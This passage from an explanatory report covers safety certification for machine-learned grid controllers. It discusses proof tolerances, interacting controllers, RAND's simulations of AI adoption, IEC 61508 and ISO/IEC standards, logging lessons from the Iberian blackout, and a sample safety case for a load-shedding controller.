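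These allowances can't all apply in full at once. A proof that covers every response up to 1 can't allow for any meter error, while one that covers responses up to 0.8 can also allow for an error of 0.01. A supplier who lists each tolerance separately may therefore make a controller look more robust than it is, so a buyer should ask which combination the proof covers.

### Controllers that are safe one at a time

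Suppose four companies each connect a copy of the voltage controller to the same substation. Each copy has a valid proof that allows for an outside disturbance of up to 0.03 per step. When the voltage falls to 0.95, all four act at once. Each then faces a disturbance of 0.09 from the other three, more than its proof allows for, and the voltage rises to 1.07. The same explanation, that the voltage was low, is correct for all four controllers.

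Real controllers can interact in this way without any machine learning. In April 2026, workers in the eastern United States took a 500-kilovolt line out of service to repair a switch. The area had several solar plants, and voltage oscillations soon spread across a wide region, stopping when the line was restored. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that, according to initial analysis, the solar plants' controllers and the surrounding grid may have become unstable together once the line was out. Investigators probably could not have worked this out from a single plant's records.

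RAND's simulations, which the first section mentioned, concern this kind of interaction. The "operators" in them are companies that generate electricity or buy it for groups of consumers, not the system operators who run control rooms. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, let these companies take turns to choose how much to produce or consume. Company *i* picks the action *a* with probability

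exp(*T*·*uᵢ*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T*·*uᵢ*(*a′*))

where *uᵢ* is the company's payoff, which includes a penalty when total production and consumption differ, and a higher *T* makes the best action more likely. The sum runs over the actions the company can consider. A company with AI considers every possible action, and one without it considers only small changes from what it is doing already.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each level of adoption. When one or three generators and the same number of buyers used AI, overall welfare rose and stayed high. With ten or twelve of each, more simulations fell towards a poor outcome, about 300 times as far below zero as the average result with few users. The cause was the occasional bad choice, which could be very large when a company with AI made it. The next company in turn often couldn't compensate.

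In its public summary, RAND attributes part of the decline to confusion among companies without AI. The model leaves out that confusion, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped. It also isn't clear that AI is the cause, because Tapia and colleagues got the same poor outcome from their version of the original model, in which every company could consider every action. Three other advantages they gave to AI users (faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger preference for the best action) did not cause the decline. They call the work exploratory, and it measures economic welfare, not overloads or blackouts.

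Limiting AI users to small changes made the simulations stable, but welfare settled about 65 times as far below zero as with few users. This supports limiting how far a controller may move at once, though such limits can come with a large loss of welfare.

### What safety certification accepts as evidence

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems. Engineers begin with the hazards, define safety functions to deal with them, and give each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, level 2 means it fails less than once in every 100 times it is needed, and level 3 less than once in every 1,000.

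The evidence for hardware is largely component failure rates, redundancy and self-diagnosis. Software doesn't wear out, so assessors look at how engineers specified, designed and tested it, and whether each safety requirement can be traced to the code and tests that cover it. The standard recommends formal proof, among other techniques, for the higher levels. The 2010 edition predates LIME and SHAP and has no role for feature attribution.

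A neural network fits this scheme badly because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. The usual workaround is to keep the network out of the safety function and use conventional equipment to guard it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers this arrangement, as well as AI inside a safety function and AI that helps engineers design one. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

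Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to go further. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements that a buyer writes into a contract. ISO/IEC's 2024 draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, covers the same three uses. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

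How often the shield intervenes matters for certification. If a learned controller proposes a dangerous action once a year, a level 2 shield should let fewer than one through per century on average. If the controller proposes one every day, the standard instead measures failures per hour, and level 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure of the shield per million hours, or about 114 years. Malik's shield vetoed the plain policy in about one step out of seven. A supplier can't fairly rate a shield for rare use and then pair it with a policy that relies on it all the time.

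Companies in industries such as rail and nuclear power often write a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each claim. An assessor can challenge any step. The format suits learned controllers because the company has to state which claims are supported by a proof and which by an explanation, so readers can see which claims have no support.

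### What blackout investigators need

The investigation of the Iberian blackout involved 49 experts, took until March 2026 and found no single root cause. The three major generation losses and the point of no return all fell within 21 seconds, from 12:32:57 to 12:33:18, and no operator could have used an explanation in that time. Connecting more shunt reactors might have helped, but Spanish operators switch them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and ENTSO-E says there was no time to connect the rest.

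WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying they could not identify why some generators had tripped before the blackout, because fault recordings were missing. The owners all said they couldn't help because they lacked the data. The exact order of events is also hard to establish, because many happened close together and the clocks did not agree well enough. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) describes 22 recommendations, including closer data sharing between the companies involved.

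The protection devices had rules that anyone could read, but without a record of the inputs, nobody could say why the devices had acted. A grid company that replaces a neural network with a decision tree but doesn't log its measurements would leave investigators in the same position. EPRI recounts that after a blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid's owner went door to door to collect event logs from thousands of solar inverters.

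EPRI says investigators should have immediate access to audio and video recordings, operators' logs, measurements, relay settings and the models in use at the time, all with reliable timestamps. For a learned controller, the records needed to replay a decision should also include the range of states that any proof covered. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. According to Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026), technicians discussed a sudden voltage drop on 31 January. Under that minimum, a company could have deleted that day's logs at the end of July, two months before the investigators published even their factual report.

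Reasons were harder to recover than facts, even though people made the decisions. In recordings that Endesa provided, Red Eléctrica's operators discuss a shortage in the south of generators able to control voltage. They say the market's dispatch order, which favours cheaper plants, is an obstacle to getting more. EPRI found nothing in the recordings to show whether the operators thought they were allowed to depart from that order.

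An investigator can ask human operators why they made a decision, but hindsight may colour their answers. An engineer can't question a learned controller, but can rerun it as often as necessary with the right version and its inputs. To find out whether cost kept the southern plants switched off, the engineer could change the price inputs and see whether the controller then starts them. This could make a learned controller easier to investigate than a team of human operators, provided the company has kept everything needed to rerun it.

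People outside the investigation may need to repeat that replay. The official panel did not assign liability, but a Spanish Senate commission held Red Eléctrica and the energy ministry primarily responsible (Insurance Journal, 2026). Researchers could not check such conclusions against the operators' official measurements, which Lara, Kroposki and colleagues say in *April 28th 2025 Iberian Blackout* were not available to them. In such a dispute, each side could also choose the reference states that give it the most favorable Shapley values, so investigators should agree on the method before anybody sees the results.

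### Dividing the work in a safety case

A safety case for the load-shedding controller might contain these claims:

| Claim | Main support | When to reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 | Proof or shield, for responses up to 0.8 and meter errors up to 0.01 | The measured response nears 0.8, or somebody connects another controller nearby |
| Consumers lose power only if the voltage would otherwise fall below 0.95 | Shield that checks every disconnection | A replay shows that a disconnection was needless |
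| The list of limits includes the serious hazards | Hazard analysis, and a review of how the policy responds across many states | An incident or a review reveals a harm that is not on the list |
| The policy does not depend on quirks of its simulator | Tests that vary one cause at a time, and trials on the real grid | Engineers retrain the policy or change the simulator |
| Investigators can reconstruct any action | A rehearsal in which outsiders replay an old decision from the records | The rehearsal fails |

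The first two claims are about limits, and explanations should not count as evidence for them. Suppose engineers check faithful explanations of 300 random decisions and find no bad reasons. They can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of decisions are made for bad reasons, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A controller that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so 1% would still be more than 1,000. Stewart and colleagues similarly call for engineering controls and redundancy around AI, in addition to transparency.

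Explanations belong mainly in the third and fourth rows, where the purpose is to find something nobody thought to forbid. An explanation that exposes a dependence on the time of day is very useful, even if the method misses other faults. The safety case shouldn't treat a sensible-looking explanation, which is much less useful, as proof that the policy is sound. In the last row, investigators use explanations after the event, and the records matter more than the choice of method.

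A company doesn't need the whole table for every controller. For a heating network with a reliable fallback, trials and good logs may be enough. For emergency load shedding, the first two rows have to be convincing before anyone connects the controller, because nobody will be able to step in.

Grids and plants also change. CISA and its partners warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, and the usual remedy is to retrain it. Retraining makes both explanations of the old policy and proofs about its weights out of date. Only the shield carries over, if its grid model is still accurate. A company that expects to retrain every month has good reason to put as many limits as it can into the shield, and to automate the tests in the fourth row to run before each new version goes live.
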